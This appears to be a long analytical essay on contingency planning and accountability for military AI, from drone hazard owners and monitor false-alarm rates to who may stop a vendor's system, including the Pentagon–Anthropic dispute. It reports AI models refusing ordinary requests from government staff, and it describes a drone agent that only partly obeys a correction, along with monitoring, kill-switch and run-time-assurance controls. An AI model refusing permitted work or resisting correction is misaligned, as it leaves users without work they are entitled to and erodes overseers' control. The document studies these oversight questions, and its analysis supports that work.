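An officer in the launcher's programme office could own the hazard that the program may misidentify vehicles on ground where nobody has tested it. The developer would have to tell her about every update and any change in how the program labels vehicles. Commanders would have to tell her before they moved a launcher to new terrain. On Thursday she would have had both pieces of information, and she could have ordered the launcher to hold fire in the pass until someone had tested it there.

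The arrangement works because it removes the guessing. If one person expects to answer for the whole loss of 100, a test that costs 30 is worth running. She doesn't have to run the test herself or understand the program's internal numbers, but she does need the power to demand information, pay for tests and restrict how the army uses the system. Without that power she is a moral crumple zone, as the operator would be, despite her higher rank. The developer's contract must also require it to inform her.

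A duty to inform can also produce too much information. A developer that worries about blame might send the owner 400 notices a month, and she could miss the one about ploughs. Each notice should explain what changed, where it could matter and what the developer suggests doing. The owner should have to reply, so that the developer knows she has read it. Officers change posts every few years, so a service needs to name a successor before the owner leaves.

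Some hazards arise from a combination of factors that have two different owners, so neither owner is responsible for the hazard itself. The circling drone would be an example if one officer owned its error rate and another its search pattern. Regular meetings between owners would help, as would assigning someone to look for such combinations.

The hardest problem is that a hazard can't be assigned to anyone until somebody has thought of it. A service can still name one person to deal with anything that isn't on the list. That person couldn't have predicted the snowplough, but could make sure that the operator in the pass knows whom to call and that every other launcher holds fire after the first unexplained shot.

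## What goes into a joint contingency plan?

The developer, the armed service and the users each control part of the response to an unexplained attack, so they have to write the plan together. They will have no time to negotiate after an attack, so the plan must settle in advance what to stop, whom to tell, and what must happen before anyone uses the system again.

Two invented cases show what such a plan might contain. In the first, a unit flies 20 sorties a night against enemy vehicles with reusable drones, each carrying two small guided bombs. The developer updates the recognition program most afternoons because the enemy keeps repainting its trucks. A few hours after the unit installs version 14, a drone bombs a farmer's tractor. In the second case, a headquarters uses a language model to summarise about 300 intelligence reports a day. After an update, the model starts leaving out words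 such as "unconfirmed", so some guesses read like facts, and nobody notices for two days.

In the drone unit's plan, the hazard owner could be the officer the service has named to deal with misidentified vehicles.

| Step | Who decides | Who acts | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before launch | Commander, within the service's approval | Operator enters them, and the drone enforces them | Neighbouring units |
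| Trigger | Service and developer, in advance | The monitoring program, or anyone who sees the symptom | Duty officer |
| Immediate action | Operator, without asking | Operator and drone | Commander |
| Fallback | Commander | Crews | Troops who were relying on the drones |
| Warning | Duty officer | Service's operations centre | Every unit with version 14, the developer, allies |
| Records | Nobody, because the plan already requires them | Unit's technician | Investigators |
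| Diagnosis | Hazard owner | Developer's engineers and service testers | Units that received the warning |
| Correction and retesting | Hazard owner | Developer corrects, service testers test | Legal reviewers, if the targets or surroundings change |
| Restart | Officer with restart authority | Commander, with a few drones first | Everyone who received the warning |
| Exercises | Service | All three parties | Allies who take part |

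### Limits set before launch

An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attacks, so its user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends compensating for this uncertainty. Users can restrict the weapon's targets, tasks, operating time, area and effects, use it only where there are no civilians, and supervise it so that they can step in. Supervision is the measure most likely to fail when the weapon behaves unexpectedly, so the others have to work without it.

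The drone unit's commander might allow attacks only in a six-square-kilometre area, until four in the morning, and with at most five drones in the air at a time. If version 14 turned out to attack everything it saw, five drones could drop ten bombs before anyone had to launch another drone, compared with 40 bombs if all 20 drones were in the air.

The original US directive on autonomous weapons required only a time limit, as Scharre (2023) points out, while the 2023 version added a limit on area and allowed for others. The commander sets these limits, but the developer has to build a drone that obeys them without a radio link.

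### Why most alarms are false

A bomb on a tractor is a clear trigger, but a late one. The unit would also like a monitor, a program that watches each drone for signs of trouble and raises an alarm before it attacks. Suppose 1 sortie in 1,000 is truly anomalous. The monitor catches 90% of these, but it also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal sorties. In 100,000 sorties, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
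|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous sorties | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal sorties | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. The share of alarms that are real is *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of sorties that are anomalous, *d* is the share of anomalous sorties that the monitor detects, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. Tests for rare diseases have the same problem, because healthy people so outnumber the sick that most positive results can be wrong.

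At 20 sorties a night, the crew would get an alarm about every five nights and a real one about every eight weeks. After eleven false alarms, they might not hurry to investigate the next one. A similar concern came up with Auto GCAS, which automatically stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that one pilot thought a single unnecessary activation would be enough to make pilots switch the system off.

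An alarm with an 8% chance of being real is still worth acting on if the response causes little disruption. If the unit recalled one drone after every alarm, it would lose about 12 flights for each anomalous one it caught. That could be worthwhile, but grounding the whole unit 12 times probably wouldn't be.

Before taking any major action in response to an alarm, the unit can ask for a second check. An officer might watch the drone's video after each alarm and confirm 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% are real. However, the unit now misses 19 anomalous sorties instead of 10. This calculation assumes that the officer and the monitor make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same dark picture, the officer may make the same mistake as the monitor.

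An alarm is more likely to be real just after an update. If 1 sortie in 50 is anomalous on a new version's first night, about 65% of that night's alarms are real. The plan could therefore require a stronger response to alarms that night than a week later.

Setting a trigger requires information from all three parties. The developer can measure how often the monitor misses problems and raises false alarms, the service knows how often similar drones have gone wrong, and the commander knows the consequences of losing a sortie.

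### When stopping is dangerous

The immediate action should be simple enough to take without knowing what went wrong. The drone could lock its bombs, climb and fly home by a preset route. Home is a good safe state if the drone has enough battery to get there. If it doesn't, it should land in an empty field chosen before launch.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that emergency cut-offs for AI systems disconnect the system if the cut-off itself fails. This makes sense for a program on an office network, where disconnection mostly causes delays, but it could be disastrous for an air-defence battery under attack.

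A battery might fire at a friendly aircraft while 12 enemy missiles are heading for the base it protects. If the battery normally stops 80% of incoming missiles, and each one that gets through kills three people on average, switching it off would lead to about 29 more deaths (12 × 0.8 × 3). Leaving it on might carry a 10% risk of killing another two-person aircrew, or 0.2 deaths on average.

The crew should keep firing, but only at objects whose flight path no aircraft could follow, while headquarters orders friendly aircraft out of the area. When the attack is over, they can hold fire completely, because stopping then adds very little risk. No crew could work this out with missiles on the way, so the service has to do it beforehand and give the crew a rule for each situation.

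Grounding a drone doesn't stop a bomb it has already released. Crews of remotely piloted aircraft sometimes steer a laser-guided missile towards an empty spot when a civilian walks into view, but how far they can move it depends on the time left. A bomb that can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared can shift its point of impact by ½ × 10 × *t*<sup>2</sup> metres in *t* seconds. That is 500 metres with ten seconds left but 45 metres with three, which might only move the explosion from a tractor to a nearby farmhouse.

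The operator therefore needs an empty spot, chosen before each attack, to which she can divert the bomb, and a time after which she no longer tries to divert it. Disarming the fuse may be better if the design allows it, but someone then has to deal with an unexploded bomb.

A stop order also has to reach the weapon. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could walk over to their equipment and disable it, as Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes. A software "kill switch" works only if the communications link is up and the machine still responds to commands. A drone that its operators can't physically reach therefore needs a way to stop itself.

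### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance lets a machine do this. A complicated program or a person normally controls the machine, while a monitor checks whether the machine is nearing a dangerous condition. If it is, a much simpler controller that engineers have thoroughly verified takes over. Engineers call the design Simplex when the takeover works like a switch between two controllers.

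Auto GCAS is the best-known military example. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

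The system only had to predict a crash and perform one manoeuvre, regardless of why the pilot had stopped flying properly. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the same approach lets a learned controller act only while its safety conditions hold, without anyone having to verify the whole controller. Engineers also don't have to repeat the safety proof whenever the main controller changes, which would suit a drone unit with daily updates.

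The simple controller has to take over before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but which no driver could stop in time. Similarly, a drone that must stay inside an area needs enough room to stop before the boundary. If it flies at speed *v* and decelerates at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is *v*<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*). At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If the takeover takes one second, the drone covers another 20 metres, so the simple controller must start taking over at least 60 metres before the boundary.

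The guarantee depends on these figures being accurate. If a strong tailwind halves the drone's braking, it needs 100 metres to stop and overshoots the boundary by 40 metres. If the enemy feeds the drone a false position, the simple controller will keep it inside the wrong area. Auto GCAS partly deals with such problems by checking the equipment it relies on and not activating when it detects a failure.

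Run-time assurance would not have saved the tractor either. The simple controller can enforce limits on area, height, time and number of bombs because it can measure them, but it can't tell a tractor from an army truck. The unit needs the complicated program because no simple, verifiable one can do that.

Engineers are trying to extend Simplex to recognition. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy leaves learned components open to shared faults, and recommends backups that use different methods or sensors. For example, a radar could check that an object is moving before the camera's software treats it as a vehicle. This would reject shadows and painted decoys, but not a moving tractor. Aviation therefore provides strong evidence that run-time assurance can prevent crashes, but not that it can prevent attacks on the wrong people.

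### Between carrying on and going home

A plan can also reduce a system's freedom in steps. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes scoring how well humans control a group of military AI agents, from 0 to 1. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 people check on the agents more often. From 0.4 to 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, and from 0.2 to 0.4 they can do little without explicit human approval. Below 0.2 they enter a safe state.

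The score equals the lowest of six measurements, including how far a correction changes an agent's behaviour, how much its beliefs differ from the operator's, and how recently the two exchanged information. In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the supposed target, but one redirects only 40% of its sensor time. The score falls to 0.58, which limits the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs and traces the false data to its source. The score returns to 0.86 within 22 minutes of the first false reading.

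Using the lowest score is cautious, but it would cause many more false alarms. If each of six measurements has an independent 1% chance of wrongly falling below its limit, the chance that at least one does is about 6%. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 sorties is anomalous and 90% of anomalous sorties are detected, only about 1.5% of alarms would be real.

The example also appears to contain a mistake. One of the six measurements is the remaining "irreversibility budget", a limit on actions that nobody can undo. It stands at 0.71 after the reset, and spent budget doesn't come back. The overall score can't exceed its lowest component, so the example's score of 0.86 is possible only if the commander had granted a new budget, which the example doesn't mention. In practice, a mistake like this could return a system to normal operation even though it had already done a lot of lasting damage.

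Sahoo's thresholds come from a proposal, not from trials. The drone unit could use cruder steps that a tired crew can remember:

- After an unconfirmed alarm, the operator must approve each bomb that drone drops.
- After a confirmed alarm, that drone flies home, and operators approve every attack by the others.
- After a wrongful attack, every drone with version 14 locks its bombs but may still fly reconnaissance.
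- After a second wrongful attack with any version, the unit grounds them all.

### Fallback, warning and records

With version 14 out of use, the drone unit could return to version 13. That version misses the repainted trucks, but the unit knows more about the errors it makes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that developers and deployers never let an AI system create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. For the drone unit, this means keeping version 13 ready to install and having operators regularly practise choosing targets themselves.

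Other units need a warning before anyone knows the cause. It only needs the version number, the symptom, the conditions and the action to take: "Version 14 bombed a tractor at night. Lock bombs on version 14. More at 0600." A full investigation takes too long to be the first warning. After the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet in December 2024, the investigating admiral advised sending the report to dozens of Navy units. The Navy published it almost a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out.

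The plan must also specify what people do when they receive a warning. The Navy already had a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. Yet almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. A better plan would have included a standing rule that everyone who hears the code word stops firing at anything they haven't positively identified as hostile, without waiting for an order.

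Civil aviation has long experience of warning every user of a faulty design, but two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a warning is sometimes not enough. The first, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people after the aircraft's software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, but let the 737 MAX keep flying. The second crash, in Ethiopia the following March, killed 157 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the type. If the danger is severe and the remedy depends on users reacting perfectly, the plan should require them to stop using the system before anyone tries that remedy.

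The list of people to warn may be longer than the developer's list of customers. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that the September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems requires American services to use one another's existing approvals and test results. This avoids duplicated work, but a fault that one service misses can spread to the others. A service that relies on another's approval should automatically join that service's warning list.

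The unit's technician must copy the evidence before reinstalling version 13, since the installation could overwrite it. The copy should include the program, the camera images, the limits the operator entered and what she saw on her screen. Aviation offers a precedent, having relied on protected flight recorders for decades. The service should keep one copy and prepare another that the developer has clearance to see.

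### Correction and restart

To find the cause, engineers can run versions 13 and 14 on the images from the attack. If only version 14 mistakes the tractor for a truck, the update is the most likely cause. If both do, the fault is probably older than the update, and locking only the bombs running version 14 was too narrow a response.

The developer might then add 1,000 pictures of tractors to the training data for version 15. Testers need tractor pictures that the developer hasn't used, because a program can memorise particular pictures without getting better at recognising tractors in general. They also have to check that version 15 hasn't become worse at recognising ambulances. The Department of Defense directive requires tests of later software changes, using automated tools wherever feasible, to show that critical safety features haven't degraded.

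Version 15 may also need approval before it goes onto the drones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its June memorandum says agencies must prevent anyone from disabling or modifying, without prior approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. The plan should therefore name someone who can approve an urgent correction at night, although people disagree about who that should be.

Restarting should always be a deliberate decision. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" systems, which return control to the main program as soon as the danger has passed, from "latched" ones, which wait for a separate release condition, such as a person's decision. Auto GCAS releases control once the jet is clear of the ground, which suits a pilot who wants to keep flying. But a drone that has bombed a tractor may bomb another, so its bombs should stay locked until a person unlocks them.

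The order that brought the Patriot's launchers to "ready" in 2003 amounted to a restart that nobody intended. A restart order should therefore name the version, the units and the limits, and the crew should read it back.

The first flights with version 15 could use three drones, with an operator approving each bomb. Sixty flights without a wrongful attack would show only that the rate of such attacks is probably below 5%, so at this stage the operator's approval provides most of the protection. If the engineers never find the cause, the officer with restart authority can keep the approval rule permanently or retire the program, but she shouldn't assume that a week without incidents means the fault has been explained.

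### Recalling a summary

The headquarters with the faulty language model has a different problem. Switching the model off is easy and harms nobody directly, but its mistakes are already in other people's documents. The plan might look like this:

| Step | Who decides | Who acts | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits beforehand | Head of intelligence | Administrators stop summaries from entering target files unchecked | Analysts and targeting staff |
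| Trigger | Head of intelligence and developer | Analysts compare a sample with the original reports | Duty intelligence officer |
| Immediate action | Duty intelligence officer | Administrators switch the model off and flag its recent summaries | Everyone with access |
| Fallback | Head of intelligence | Analysts summarise urgent reports by hand | Commanders who will receive fewer summaries |
| Warning and recall | Duty intelligence officer | Records staff trace and withdraw the summaries | Everyone who received or reused them, including allies |
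| Records | Nobody, because the plan already requires them | Administrators save the model version, instructions, source reports and summaries | Investigators |
| Diagnosis | Hazard owner for the summariser | Developer and analysts rerun the reports on both versions | Other headquarters with the same model |
| Correction and retesting | Hazard owner for the summariser | Developer corrects, analysts test on unfamiliar reports | The same headquarters |
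| Restart | Officer with restart authority | Analysts, with routine reports first | Everyone who received the recall |
| Exercises | Head of intelligence | Developer, records staff, analysts and targeting staff | Partners who receive the reports |

The trigger has to come from checking a sample of summaries, because dropping the word "unconfirmed" causes no visible malfunction. If 2% of summaries have lost an important warning and analysts check 20 a day, they have a 55% chance of finding at least one within two days. If they check 100 on the first day after an update, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one that day.

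By the time somebody notices, the model has written 600 summaries, and about 12 are wrong, but nobody knows which. Records staff can find the summaries most at risk by searching the original reports for words such as "unconfirmed" and "possibly". They should start with any summary that has contributed to a proposed target, and the commander should suspend those targets until an analyst has read the originals. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes a similar rule for AI that has acted too fast for its overseers to keep up. People should halt it, examine everything it did in the meantime, repair the harm and change the design before restarting it.

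A recall can easily miss copies. Suppose each office passes the recall on to 90% of the people who received its documents. If a mistake has passed through three offices, the recall reaches about 73% of the people at the end of the chain. A central register that links every later document to the original summary would let records staff contact all the recipients directly. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that users should be able to see which model, version, data and rules shaped an output. A register needs the same information, which has to stay attached to the text when someone pastes a sentence into a new report.

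An intelligence failure before the Iraq war shows what can happen otherwise. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi defector had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Analysts still used the account in a national intelligence estimate that October, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, drew on it in his speech to the United Nations the following February. The case didn't involve a language model, but it suggests that issuing a warning is much easier than removing a false claim from everything that relies on it. Registers for AI-written intelligence are still mostly a proposal.

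The fallback is likely to be slow. If the headquarters has kept four analysts who can each summarise three reports an hour, they will get through 96 in an eight-hour shift, less than a third of the usual 300. The head of intelligence has to decide beforehand which reports they will summarise first.

### Telling allies and adversaries

An ally that flies the same drones needs the same warning, but the details may be secret. The two governments can agree in advance on a short warning format that reveals little, such as "Version 14 may misidentify farm vehicles. Approve each attack." The ally should decide for itself when to resume flights, since its drones may fly over different terrain. Aviation regulators made separate decisions about returning the 737 MAX to service. The United States cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020 and the European Union two months later, while Chinese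 airlines didn't fly it with passengers again until January 2023.

It is harder to tell an adversary that an attack was unintended. The best precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The two countries agreed to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations, keep surveillance ships at a safe distance and use agreed signals when their ships manoeuvred close together. Their navies met every year to discuss incidents.

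The agreement couldn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 two Soviet warships intentionally bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. The agreement also depended on each ship having a crew who could read a signal and choose to respond. The same is true of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on in 2014. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021, but the major military powers have no such agreement.

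A contingency plan should let any duty officer take an emergency call and order a pause, so that a warning isn't delayed until one particular person is available. In September 2016, aircraft from the American-led coalition mistakenly bombed Syrian soldiers near Deir ez-Zor. A Russian officer called the line that Russia and the coalition had set up to avoid accidents, but waited for his usual contact instead of telling whoever answered. The American investigation found that the wait lasted 27 minutes, during which the aircraft carried out 15 of their 37 strikes.

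Saying nothing after an accident can also be dangerous. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan, killing nobody. India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. If an autonomous weapon had fired the missile, Pakistan might also have wondered whether more were coming.

In a useful first message, the sender would explain what happened, state that nobody ordered it, and list what it has stopped. An adversary may suspect a trick, so the sender should add something the other side can check, such as keeping that type of drone 50 kilometres from the border for a day. A state can safely reveal only so much. It can announce that it has grounded some attack drones, but announcing that it has switched off its air defences would be reckless. Such messages are more useful in a crisis than in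 a full-scale war, when an enemy has little reason to care whether one more attack on its soldiers was intended.

### Rehearsing the plan

Exercises reveal which parts of a plan don't work. If stopping version 14 everywhere requires five people in a row to answer their phones, and each answers 90% of the time, the chain works only 59% of the time. If each has an equally reliable deputy, so that someone answers at each step 99% of the time, the chain works 95% of the time. This assumes the same network failure doesn't cut off everyone at once.

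The *Gettysburg* had spent nearly 60% of its time at sea away from the carrier it was supposed to protect. An official in the strike group told investigators that the group had rushed through a two-day joint exercise with no chance to say "that does not work" and try something else. Equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and sharing data had been failing for weeks, but the crew believed it was working on the night of the accident. A good exercise would therefore disable equipment the plan relies on and leave time to repeat whatever goes wrong.

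Some tests can take place during normal operations. Sahoo suggests sending AI agents small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands, to check that they still obey. A headquarters could run a similar test by planting a marked false report in a training copy of its system, ordering a recall, and counting how many copies of the report remain after an hour.

The drone unit should sometimes continue an exercise well beyond the first stop, to a second morning when the engineers still haven't found the fault, an ally wants to know whether its own drones are safe, and the commander needs version 14 back by nightfall.

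## Who may stop, change or restart a system that a company built?

The drone unit's plan assumes that the army can lock the bombs, go back to version 13 and install version 15 whenever it likes. A company that keeps some control over its software after delivery might be able to do these things itself, or stop the army from doing them. In 2026 the American government set out its position on such control in a presidential memorandum, and it fought Anthropic over a related question in two courts.

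### What a company can still do after delivery

A company can keep control in several ways. It may host the software on its own computers, issue updates, or run usage filters, which are programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Its licence may forbid certain uses. It may also have remote access to the customer's machines, or engineers who work beside the customer's staff. How much each of these is worth depends on where the software runs:

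| Lever | Model in the company's cloud | Model on a classified network | Software sealed inside a munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Company can switch it off in minutes | Government or its contractor runs it | The munition runs it |
| Updates | Company can change it, perhaps without the user noticing | Company supplies a new version, and the government installs it | Technicians install them at a depot |
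| Usage filters | Company can block requests as they arrive | Only filters that came with the model | Only rules built in before delivery |
| Licence | Company can end it and cut off access | Company can sue or refuse to renew | The same, unless the software checks an expiry date |
| Remote access | Company already has it | None, unless the government grants it | None after launch |
| Own engineers | At the company | Only those with clearance, inside the headquarters | At the depot |

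In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

A company has much less control over its system on a classified network. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the limits for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national-security agencies. After Anthropic hands over the model, it can't access it, change it or shut it down. It also can't see what officials ask the model. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything.

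The company therefore influences such a model mainly before delivery, through training. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. A model on a classified network could also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company knowing.

A company can disable a munition by letting something in it expire. For example, a missile's software might check a digital certificate that lapses after two years. If the company stops renewing certificates, or forgets to, the missiles stop working without anyone sending a shutdown command. A ministry should ask for a list of everything in a weapon that expires.

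### What the June memorandum requires

The White House's June memorandum directs national-security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

The word "capability" makes this rule stricter than a ban on use, because a contract can forbid a company to use an off switch without removing the switch. To remove the capability, an agency would have to run the software on its own network or fit a lock that only an official can open.

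The sentence is also ambiguous. "Without Federal Government knowledge and approval" could apply only to modifying a system. No company could then have the ability to disable one, even if the government wanted it to. Or the phrase could apply to the whole list, and a company could hold a switch that works only with an official's agreement. The second reading seems more sensible, because the government could then use a company's help in an emergency. The memorandum also doesn't define "materially". Most updates fall somewhere between correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, which surely isn't material, and lowering a drone's attack threshold, which surely is.

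The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" covers unintentional loss of performance and technical malfunctions as well as attacks, so it would include responding to a program that starts to mistake harvesters for tanks. Its definition of "controllability" doesn't say who has to monitor and correct a system. Since the vendor clause stops companies from acting alone, the government needs people who understand the system well enough to monitor and correct it.

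As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

### A fault discovered during operations

Suppose a headquarters at war uses a program on a classified network to propose targets. Engineers at the company that built the program test their own copy and find that, in 1 proposal in 500, it attaches one target's coordinates to another target's description. The headquarters receives 300 proposals a day, and its reviewers catch three-quarters of these errors. If the headquarters strikes every target that passes review, it will hit a wrong place about once a week (300 ÷ 500 × 0.25 = 0.15 a day).

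The memorandum doesn't forbid the company to call the headquarters, because reporting a fault modifies nothing. But it doesn't require the company to call, name an official who has to answer or set a deadline for a decision. The company can't stop the program, and can't change it until the government approves. If approval takes four weeks, the headquarters will hit about four wrong places before the change, compared with an average of 0.3 if it takes 48 hours.

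The headquarters could do even better by acting on the company's warning. It could switch the program off or, without any new software, have reviewers check every set of coordinates against the original image. In the first hours, the warning is therefore more useful than the correction.

A correction may also take longer than people expect. According to the California order, Anthropic can't update a Claude model the way it would update conventional software and has to train a new model to replace it. An emergency correction to a language model would probably mean changing the instructions or checks around the model, or going back to an older model.

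The termination rule might discourage the company from warning the government at all. An official who resented frequent warnings, each with a request to restrict the program, could call them a pattern of limiting the government's use of it. That would be a strained reading of the memorandum, but a company with a large contract might not want to take the risk.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

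The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see the termination rule as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The dispute was over permitted uses rather than a fault, but both sides argued about who could stop a system.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted the policy at first, but in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar term.

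Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. He told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing its operations.

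On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

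The evidence was mixed on whether Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon claimed in a memo of 2 March that it could. The government later dropped this claim, and nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access. The remaining worry was that Anthropic might tamper with a future model before delivering it.

Emil Michael, who wrote the memo and negotiated for the Pentagon, also said that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that the company ever asked for an approval role in operations. If Michael's account is right, a company executive would have decided whether the contract allowed a particular operation while officers waited. The Pentagon would still have had the technical ability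 to go ahead without asking.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the first designation was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and hadn't given the company a chance to respond. The law concerns covert sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no basis for applying it to an open disagreement over contract terms. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

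On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The second law covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, so the majority didn't require hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

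Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted a possible military operation would break its terms. The California order appears to describe the same two episodes differently. In its account, the refusals came from a commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had "questioned" the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The dissenting judge in Washington would have required malicious intent under the second law too.

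On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The California injunction blocks the first designation, but the Pentagon can still use the second to exclude Claude from its contracts.

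The majority's reasoning could apply to many other companies, since every developer trains its own models and most supply new versions. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's fear that a model might refuse to work during an operation is still reasonable, because a refusal could get soldiers killed. A military service can test for refusals before fielding a model, but it will miss some rare ones, so it also needs a second model or trained staff to take over.

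### What other companies accept

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so his remark isn't independent evidence of how well the arrangement works.

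Other large developers had already relaxed their terms. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policy in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors that November, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Customers can download Llama and run it themselves, and Meta can't switch off or correct their copies, so its licence is almost its only means of controlling how they use it.

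"Any lawful use" settles who chooses the purpose, but it doesn't make a model reliable for that purpose. An attack on a tank in a snowstorm may be lawful even if nobody has tested the software in those conditions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare rested largely on a claim about reliability, which the Pentagon could check with tests, while its limit on surveillance was mostly about what a government should be allowed to do, which no test could settle.

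### Should a company be able to stop a system?

The first argument against a company veto is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and a court martial can try an officer, but neither has much power over a company's executives. MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it.

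Giving a company a switch to stop a system also raises practical objections. The company usually can't see what would happen if it used the switch. Its engineers might correctly decide that an air-defence program is faulty and switch it off while missiles are on their way to a base. An enemy could also steal the switch, and would have a strong reason to try if it could stop 500 launchers at once.

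The company, however, may be the only party that knows about a fault, because it has the engineers and the training data and hears from other customers. An officer in the middle of a campaign may underestimate a warning because the system has been so useful. A company also has a real moral complaint if it cannot intervene when its product kills the wrong people. Amodei made a version of this argument when he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to unrestricted use.

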